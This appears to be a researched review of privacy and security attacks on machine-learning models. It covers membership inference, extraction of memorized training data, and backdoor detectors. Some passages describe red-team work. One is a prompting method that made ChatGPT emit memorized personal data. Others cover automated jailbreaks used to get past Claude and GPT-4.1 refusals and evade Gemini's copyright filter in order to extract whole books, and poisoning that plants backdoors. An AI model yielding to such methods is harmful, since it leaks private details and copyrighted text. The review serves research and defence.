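Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 actually were members. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the attack did better than chance, but more than a quarter of its most confident claims were wrong. Recognizing a text is also a much weaker success than recovering it, and the researchers could not extract any of the 713 members from the model with meaningful probability.

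The AUCs may also be slightly too high because the random halves overlap, which is the design that Jälkö and colleagues criticised. But the largest model that Hayes and colleagues tested had about a billion parameters, far fewer than many current open-weight models, so the results do not show how high the risk could be for those larger models.

### Fine-tuned models reveal much more

Many public language models have been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers often train on this data several times, and it may include private documents. An outsider can usually download the original model too and see what fine-tuning changed.

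*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack that uses this comparison. The attack concentrates on the tokens in a passage that the fine-tuned model still fails to predict. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the increase is 9.5 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.05 as for one with a probability of 0.90. Fine-tuning on a passage therefore leaves a larger trace on the difficult tokens, even if their probabilities remain too low for the model to choose them.

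For each of these tokens, the attacker subtracts the log probability in the original model from that in the fine-tuned one. The score is

EZ = total of the increases / total of the decreases

Suppose the changes for a passage are +0.9, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3. Its score is 1.6/0.2, or 8. A new passage might have changes of +0.3, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.5, for a score of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The attacker needs only the token probabilities from the two models and does not have to train anything.

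Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model for three passes and tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, each 128 tokens long. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 82.6% of the members among news articles from the XSum dataset, 66.3% among Wikipedia text and 39.4% among short news items from AG News. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 33.1% of the XSum members.

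The fine-tuning method made a large difference. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains a small number of added weights. The next table gives the share of XSum members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
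| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

But LoRA does not guarantee privacy. On AG News, the attack found 46.7% of the members from a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, more than it found from the fully fine-tuned GPT-2. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration. A developer choosing between the methods would also need to compare the resulting models' performance, since a model that has learned less tends to leak less.

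The attack also makes predictable errors related to passage length. In a further test on GPT-2-XL with passages of varying length, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, and the members it missed were longer than average. Its success does not carry over to pre-training, which Ilić and colleagues leave as an open problem because each text's trace is much fainter.

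### Inserting texts at random

For large pre-trained models, training hundreds of reference models costs too much. Wei and colleagues instead controlled part of the training data to get reliable answers. They built Hubble, a set of open-weight models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They collected book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. For some smaller sets, they used fewer of these counts. They also removed 7,540 existing documents that matched the texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate.

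The texts assigned zero copies are the non-members. Because the texts to insert were chosen at random, an attack can't use differences in date or style to identify the members. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

Wei and colleagues tested four attacks that need no reference models. The next table shows the AUCs of two of them on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The loss attack uses the model's average loss over the whole text. Min-K%++ focuses on the least likely tokens and adjusts each token's score for the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives.

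| Copies in training data | Book passages, loss | Book passages, Min-K%++ | Biographies, loss | Biographies, Min-K%++ | Test questions, loss | Test questions, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
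| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

These attacks could barely identify texts that appeared once in the training data, but they identified those that appeared 64 times almost perfectly. This supports Hayes and colleagues' finding that repetition increases exposure, and extends it to a model eight times the size of their largest. Min-K%++ worked better than the simple loss attack on texts with few copies but, surprisingly, worse on texts with many.

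The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the rest of the training data was larger. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout, which agrees with Hayes and colleagues' observation that texts used late in training were more exposed.

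Outsiders cannot use this method on a model that has already been trained. But a developer could add random test texts to the training data and publish the results with the model. These texts would have to resemble the data the developer is worried about, because a test with invented biographies may reveal little about medical notes. Even within Hubble, the attacks identified some texts more easily than others with the same number of copies.

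### What a low average score can hide

The Hubble results also show that an average can understate the risk to some people. When Wei and colleagues counted all the inserted book passages as members, however many times each was inserted, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.629. This figure combines passages that the attack could barely identify with others that it identified perfectly. For a person whose biography appears on dozens of websites, the result for 64 copies is more relevant than the average.

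A low score can also come from a weak attack. In tests by Ilić and colleagues on the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on XSum, the simple loss attack found 5.5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while EZ-MIA found 82.6%. An auditor who had used only the loss attack would have missed most of the leakage. This is a reason to treat the AUC of about 0.565 on SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 classifiers as a minimum.

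The low LiRA scores in Hayes and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence of limited leakage, because the researchers knew which examples were in the training data and used many reference models. The scores indicate that an outsider would struggle to prove that a similar model was trained on a typical web text if the text appeared only once in the data. A copyright owner could not rely on such a test as proof, and a developer could not use a negative result to prove that the text was absent.

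Al Sahili and colleagues cite a statistical review in which membership attacks on language models often did poorly overall, yet a significant number of individual texts were easy to classify. To find out whether such texts are truly exposed, researchers have to repeat the attack on several separately trained models and check whether the same texts stand out each time. If only one version of a model has been released, outsiders would have to train the others themselves.

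## Extracting training data from language models

Data extraction can give an attacker text they have never seen. It is usually harder than membership inference, but researchers have extracted contact details, code and, in a few cases, nearly complete novels from language models.

### Discoverable and extractable memorization

In the usual test, the tester takes a passage known to be in the training data, commonly 100 tokens long, gives the model the first half (the prefix) and checks whether it generates the second half (the suffix) exactly. If it does, the suffix is discoverably memorized. A passage is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it.

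Suppose the training data include an email signature with a name, an address and a phone number. The developer can enter the name and address and see whether the model adds the right number. An outsider who has never seen the signature must find a prompt that produces it, and then work out whether the number is real. The first test helps a developer estimate how much the model has memorized, while the second shows how much of that an outsider could obtain.

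Until 2023, tests with and without access to the training data produced very different results. Researchers who prompted language models with prefixes of about 50 tokens from the training data found that many models had memorized roughly 1% of that data. The best-known attack without such access, on GPT-2 in 2021, recovered about 600 verified passages, or 0.00001% of the training data. Either prompts made without the training data were much less effective, or attackers were already extracting a lot of training data but could not confirm it. The GPT-2 team had to check its results by hand with Google searches.

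*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) repeated the GPT-2 attack on many models, automated the checking, and found that the second explanation was mostly right.

### A billion tokens from each model

The researchers began with nine fully open models, whose developers had released both the weights and the training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from it, and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data. They needed the training data only to check the results, so an attacker without it could have produced the same output.

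A simple search would have to read through the whole training set for every piece of output. Nasr and colleagues instead built a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in a text, ordered by the words that follow it. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the list is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

To find "the dog", the software compares it with the middle entry in the alphabetical list. The phrase comes later in the alphabet, so the software discards the first half of the list. It repeats this process on the remaining entries until it finds the phrase or runs out of entries. Each comparison halves the list, so searching a text with a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons.

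The researchers set the 50-token minimum to rule out coincidental matches. When they compared large training sets with news articles written after those sets were created, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded repetitive output such as long runs of spaces.

Here are the results for seven of the nine models. The other two are versions of Pythia trained on data with fewer duplicates.

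| Model | Parameters | Share of output in matching runs | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

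The last column counts overlapping strings, so it greatly exceeds the number of separate passages. For example, a memorized passage of 60 tokens contains eleven different 50-token strings. Even so, the attack recovered far more passages than the 600 from GPT-2. Within each family, the larger models produced more distinct strings. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because the developers used different data and trained for different lengths of time.

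### Why a small sample can misrank models

In the table, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model produced more memorized strings than the largest GPT-Neo model. When Nasr and colleagues generated more text, GPT-Neo overtook Pythia, which increasingly repeated strings it had already produced while GPT-Neo continued to produce new ones.

The share of output that matches training data measures how often a model produces memorized text, and says little about how much different text it can produce. Take two invented models. Model A outputs a memorized passage 5% of the time but has only 100 to draw on. Model B does so 2% of the time and has 10,000. If each model is equally likely to output any of its memorized passages, the expected numbers of distinct passages are:

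| Outputs generated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 39 | about 20 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 1,810 |

A tester who stopped after 1,000 outputs would conclude that model A had memorized more.

Generating hundreds of billions of tokens costs too much for most testers, so Nasr and colleagues tried to predict the total from a smaller sample. They used the Good–Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is

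chance that the next memorized string is new = strings seen exactly once / all memorized strings seen, counting repeats

If a model has produced 20 memorized strings and 15 of them appeared only once, the next memorized string has about a 75% chance of being new. The researchers simulated one step after another to estimate how many distinct memorized strings a much longer run would produce. The estimates were far too low when they were based on too little output. From a billion tokens, the researchers predicted at least 3.6 million distinct strings for the largest GPT-Neo, but they found more than 30 million with 500 times as much output.

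They also used that model to compare the two definitions of memorization, on 16,647 sequences from an earlier study.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered 36% of the discoverable sequences without using any of their true prefixes. It also recovered 618 sequences that the prefix test had missed, probably because that test considered only one continuation for each prefix. Testing with true prefixes is therefore a useful guide to what an attacker could extract, but not a strict upper limit. The table also does not show how much of the whole training set the model had memorized, since about 30% of these sequences were discoverable, far above the usual 1%.

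### Models with undisclosed training data

Most open-weight models come without their training data. To test these, Nasr and colleagues combined four large public collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it for the models' outputs. A long match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because the model is very unlikely to have written it by coincidence. Memorized text that is missing from the collection isn't counted, so the results are minimums.

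Every model that Nasr and colleagues tested produced memorized text. The share of output in matching runs was 0.094% for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, 0.294% for LLaMA with 7 billion and 0.789% for LLaMA with 65 billion. They think training length affects this share, since OPT was trained for relatively few steps and LLaMA for many.

Mistral and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters, are similar in accuracy, but the result in this test was 0.515% for Mistral and 0.069% for Falcon. Uneven coverage of the two models' training data could produce such a gap, but poor coverage is unlikely to explain Falcon's low result because one of the four collections is a large part of the data used to train Falcon.

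### Extraction from ChatGPT

The attack at first seemed to fail against gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Only 0.02% of its output matched the collection, the lowest rate of any model in the study. A related OpenAI model without the chat format, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had the highest rate among models with undisclosed training data, at 0.852%.

Developers make a chatbot by taking a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and training it to answer questions and decline some requests. Nasr and colleagues found a way of prompting ChatGPT that made it write ordinary web text instead of responding like a chatbot. It then produced memorized text about 150 times as often as it normally did. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing it.

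The extracted text included code, passages from novels and personal details. Of the 15,000 outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers or email addresses. Of the outputs that appeared to contain such details, 85.8% contained genuine ones.

The nine-terabyte collection missed about half of the memorized text. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in the collection. They also guessed that ChatGPT had memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token strings. That estimate is much weaker evidence because it assumes that further attacks on ChatGPT would follow the same curve as attacks on the largest GPT-Neo.

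The usual prefix test would have missed nearly all of this training data. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest examples that ChatGPT had already produced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. So a chatbot can pass the prefix test even though it has memorized the text, and an outside tester without access to the base model may have no easy way to tell.

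### The probability of extracting a passage

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer for each passage. But language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a passage once and fail the next time. For anyone who has the weights, a more informative measure is the extraction probability:

extraction probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here k is the number of tokens in the suffix, and each p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given the prefix and the correct suffix tokens before it. The tester can get all the probabilities from one pass of the full text through the model, without generating anything.

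If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, the extraction probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An attacker can try more than once, though. For extraction probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The next table shows how quickly the result changes.

| Probability of each token | One attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
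|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A passage with an extraction probability of 0.5% is therefore unlikely to appear by accident but easy to obtain by persistence.

The yes-or-no test often uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token. This can understate the risk of extraction. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to 49 of the correct tokens in a 50-token suffix, but 0.45 to the remaining one and 0.55 to a wrong alternative. Greedy decoding will never produce the suffix, but random sampling will produce it 45% of the time. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If every correct token is the most likely choice but has a probability of only 0.4, greedy decoding will always produce the suffix, but random sampling almost never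 will.

### Whole books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 17 models. They chose 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used as training data.

For each book, the researchers took a 100-token passage, calculated the probability of extracting its second half given the first, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process to the end. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 passages. The overlap matters because a passage that starts in the middle of a sentence may be much harder to extract than one that starts a few characters later. The researchers then calculated how much of the book's text lay in at least one second half with an extraction probability above a given threshold.

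| Model | Book | 75% or more | 50% or more | 10% or more | 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
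| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

In the first *Harry Potter* book, 43% of the text lies in 50-token passages that Llama 3.1 70B has at least a 50% chance of reproducing exactly when given the preceding 50 tokens. The share rises to 91% when the threshold is lowered to a 1% chance. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the share is below 0.4% at both thresholds.

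Both novels were in the training data of all three models, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model memorizes either. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized much less of *Harry Potter*. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had an extraction probability of 35.2%, compared with 21.0% for Llama 1 65B.

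Cooper and colleagues had expected models to memorize more of popular books because other sources repeat parts of them. This explanation fits the Hubble results on repeated texts, but it is only likely here because nobody counted how often each novel's text appeared in Llama's training data.

The tester supplies a new piece of the real text for every passage, so these percentages don't mean that a user could ask for the book and receive 91% of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first line of the first chapter and had it continue from its own output. They used beam search rather than random sampling, keeping several promising continuations and extending the best ones. They also inserted the chapter headings, since the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. After nine attempts with different settings, they had a nearly complete copy of the book,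 with a word-level similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same procedure produced no near-verbatim text from *Sandman Slim*, however long the prompt.

### What an average extraction rate hides

Most reports on new models give one extraction rate for a random sample of training data. Cooper and colleagues found low average extraction rates across Books3 for all the models they compared. Those averages are accurate, but they are poor predictors of the extraction rate for a particular book.

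If a model has memorized 900 of the 1,000 passages in one book and two of the 1,000 passages in each of 49 others, its average rate is 998 out of 50,000, or about 2%. The rate is 90% for the first book and 0.2% for each of the others. An author who wants to know whether a model has memorized their work needs a test on that work, because neither a developer's low average nor a researcher's success in extracting *Harry Potter* answers that question.

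The 50 books can't be used to estimate what share of Books3 the models memorized, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included bestsellers, academic books and works by authors who were suing Meta, to compare different cases. A random sample from the collection of 200,000 books would contain far fewer bestsellers. Most of the 50 books showed little memorization in any model, with some exceptions among the largest Llama models.

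### How high a probability shows memorization

Some sentences, such as one beginning "the capital of France is", are so predictable that a language model can complete them correctly without having memorized the source. To show memorization, a tester therefore has to compare the model's completions of training text with its completions of similar text that it can't have seen.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, made this comparison for OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from later entries. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction.

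With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the earlier passages and only one of the later ones. That passage contained text from the training data. This result supports the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues had chosen by comparing news articles, and it is a reason to distrust studies that count much shorter matches.

Testers can also mistake text supplied by the prompt for memorized text. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it repeated training text and new text equally well, which is evidence only that it had copied from the prompt. Less obvious versions of this mistake occur in published research. One method is to search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and count success as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne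 Gretzky. It also worked for a similar statement that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

To turn the comparison into a test with a known error rate, they rank each passage against unseen ones from the same kind of source:

p-value = (1 + unseen passages with an equal or higher score) / (1 + all unseen passages)

The score is usually the extraction probability. If a passage scores higher than all 99 unseen comparison passages, its p-value is 1/100. A tester who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.01 or below will, on average, wrongly label 1% of unseen passages as memorized, as long as the comparison passages are similar to the tested passage and were absent from the training data. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, since a different prompt might extract it.

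For single books, the researchers compared an older novel with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations from works the model could have seen, then took the highest extraction probability in the newer book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and essentially none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*. Unlike the Wikipedia results, these percentages have no known false-positive rate, because each threshold comes from only one comparison book.

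Much of this memorized text would take too many attempts for any attacker to extract. To have a 95% chance of generating a passage with an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%. Under the same limit, the share is 18.7% if the output may differ from the original by up to five tokens, so exact matching misses some text that the model has memorized imperfectly.

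Cooper and colleagues propose to call a passage extractably memorized only if its probability exceeds that of comparable unseen text and an attacker could generate it within a stated number of attempts. Unlike the definition that Nasr and colleagues used, theirs allows the tester to supply a true prefix, which an attacker without the original text would not have. Two studies that both report "extractable memorization" may therefore be measuring different threats.

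### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies that offer chatbots add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and they don't show outsiders the probabilities needed for the calculations above. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these companies' models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the next words roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text.

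Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published automated method to get past the refusals. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The table shows how much of the book the researchers then recovered.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the book |
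|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers counted matches strictly. They joined matching passages only if the gaps between them were very short, then discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words. They didn't count passages that came in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but its 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words.

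For Gemini and Grok, only the opening request succeeded without any special effort. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early runs, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings until this stopped happening. They observed that later stages of the experiment evaded system-level safeguards on all four services.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the four models. They chose the settings that extracted the most text from each model, and they mainly report one run per book. The settings considerably affected how much they recovered from Gemini. GPT-4.1's low result is also partly due to the method. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more from GPT-4.1, though they had to supply more of the book's real text. It is not possible to tell from a refusal how much a model has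 memorized.

The results for *Harry Potter* again don't generalize well to other books. The researchers tried to extract thirteen older books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. For one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, none of the four models reproduced any text beyond the opening.

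The developers have not published their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed to continue its opening. The models were therefore unlikely to be guessing the text of the older books from style and plot. It is also very hard to explain how they could reproduce passages of several thousand words without memorization.

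All four models date from 2025, and the percentages do not apply to the newer models their developers have since released. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce verbatim text from copyrighted books that it would not normally output. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 test books.

### What models reproduce without an attack

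A model may output memorized text even when the user isn't trying to extract it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* calls this regurgitation, to distinguish it from deliberate extraction. Attack results alone can't show how common regurgitation is.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two with a method called PropMe. They used three open-weight models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (32 billion). DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. They tested it separately on its English and Danish data, giving four pairs of model and dataset. For each pair, they generated about 10,000 outputs in each setting and searched the full training data for matches.

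The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, with the lowest and highest shares among the four pairs.

| What the model received | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9% | 41.4% |

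Ordinary sentences led to far less memorized text than true prefixes did. More surprisingly, with no prompt (last row), three of the four pairs reproduced about as much as they did with true prefixes, or more. The highest figure is for OLMo 3. DFM Decoder reproduced less of its English data because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score:

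score = reproduction without an attack / (reproduction without an attack + reproduction under attack)

A score of 0.5 means that the attack made no difference. The score was applied to near-verbatim recall, which measures how much of a matching document the output reproduces. Comma's average recall was 0.035 without a prompt and 0.029 with true prefixes, for a score of about 0.55. For ordinary sentences, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 across the four pairs. The score does not measure how much text a model reproduces. A model that almost never reproduces text could score 0.5, so readers also need the two original values.

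Most of what the models wrote without a prompt was harmless, largely software licences, code, web-page templates and formulaic newspaper notices that occur many times in the training data. But when Barmina and colleagues counted only text that appears once in the training data, 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt still contained a long match, compared with 5.1% of outputs from true prefixes.

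In the first version of the study, from June 2026, Barmina and colleagues tested only Comma and DFM Decoder. They found that the models could reveal training data when directly prompted but rarely did so in more common use. The later version also found this to be rare with ordinary sentences, but not with every input that isn't an attack.

Neither version measures how often chatbot users receive memorized text. All three models are base models, and the prompts did not come from real conversations. Real users also ask about books by title or author, which could bring out more memorized text than an everyday sentence. Barmina and colleagues expect that training a model to be a chatbot could make it more or less likely to reproduce text.

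Developers may use conversations or other private material for this further training. The ChatGPT attack offers little evidence on how much of this post-training data an outsider could extract. The instruct model could complete most of the passages that the chat model had produced, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the text came from the original training data the two models shared. Barmina and colleagues left chatbots out partly because checking the outputs would have required the post-training data. The membership inference results on fine-tuned models are a reason for concern, but they do not show how much of the data an attacker could recover.

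## Checking public models for backdoors and adversarial inputs

People who download a public model usually can't see how its developer trained it. An attacker can add a backdoor to a useful model and upload it to a public repository. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe two other routes: an attacker may plant poisoned web pages for developers to collect as training data, or a developer may include poisoned data by accident. Because large models are expensive to train, many people reuse the same few, and one backdoor can reach many users. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

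A full test of a backdoor detector measures the share of backdoored models it catches and the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues assumed that SecurityNet's benchmark models were clean, so they could measure only false alarms, and a detector that called every model clean would have scored perfectly.

### Three detectors for image classifiers

Neural Cleanse inspects the classifier itself by searching, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the classifier put every test picture in that class when applied to all of them. The change normally has to be large because, for example, it must make ships, frogs and trucks all look like birds. If someone has planted a backdoor that leads to "bird", a few pixels are enough. If the smallest changes for nine classes each covered between 60 and 90 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, and the change for the tenth covered 9, Neural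 Cleanse would flag the tenth class as an outlier and return the pattern it had found.

STRIP and NEO check incoming pictures for backdoor triggers. STRIP overlays other images on each picture, ten by default. The model's predictions for an ordinary picture vary, because each blend looks partly like something else. If the picture contains a trigger, the prediction tends to stay the same. NEO covers a small region of the picture with the picture's dominant colour. If the prediction changes, the covered patch may be a trigger, so NEO pastes it onto the other test pictures. It reports a backdoor if the patch changes the predictions for more than 80% of them.

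Zhang and colleagues ran all three on benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They measured the running time on one CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18.

| Detector | False-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate, SVHN | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802 seconds |
| STRIP | 0% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| NEO | 0% | 0% | 18 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues looked at the patterns Neural Cleanse had produced to decide whether its alarms were false. They published two examples. The pattern for an SVHN classifier shows the digit 8, and the one for a CIFAR-10 classifier shows the outline of a bird, the class it leads to. Neither looks like a small planted patch. Neural Cleanse had in effect redrawn each picture as a member of the class, which would work on a clean classifier too. The researchers concluded that all the alarms were false. The two examples support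 this, but someone judging by eye could miss a backdoor whose trigger is large or shaped like an object.

A clean model can also have a weakness that works like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, for instance, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this even though nobody planted it. Some of Neural Cleanse's alarms might therefore point to real flaws.

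Testing every class may also produce false alarms. Suppose the sizes of the smallest changes in clean classifiers follow a bell curve, and a detector flags any class more than two standard deviations below the mean. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, so a classifier with ten independent classes has a 21% chance of at least one. That is close to the CIFAR-10 rate, but SVHN also has ten classes and its rate was much lower, so the number of classes is at most part of the explanation.

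More classes also require more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Neural Cleanse would take at least 100 times as long for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, or more than 22 hours per model.

The perfect scores of STRIP and NEO are weak evidence that these detectors can check a downloaded model for backdoors. Both look for a trigger in the incoming picture, and the researchers used only clean pictures, so a backdoored classifier would probably have passed too. STRIP and NEO can monitor a classifier in use, but they can't check it beforehand unless the tester already has a picture with the trigger.

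### When most alarms are false

Suppose a website hosts 1,000 classifiers, of which 10 have backdoors. A detector catches all ten and has Neural Cleanse's false-positive rate for CIFAR-10.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 10 | 0 |
| 990 clean models | 207 | 783 |

Only 10 of the 217 alarms (4.6%) are real. With the SVHN false-positive rate of 13.7%, the share would rise to 6.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1%. Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors. If it is below 1%, an even smaller share of the alarms will be real.

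The detector would still be useful as a first filter, because a person would have to examine 217 models instead of 1,000. Filtering the 1,000 models would take about nine days at 802 seconds per model.

### Adversarial inputs

Zhang and colleagues left adversarial inputs out of their main study because other benchmarks already covered them, but they report a simple test in an appendix. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once:

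altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

In FGSM, the gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The method brightens the pixels where this would raise the loss and darkens the others, all by the same amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel of 0.50 becomes 0.53 or 0.47.

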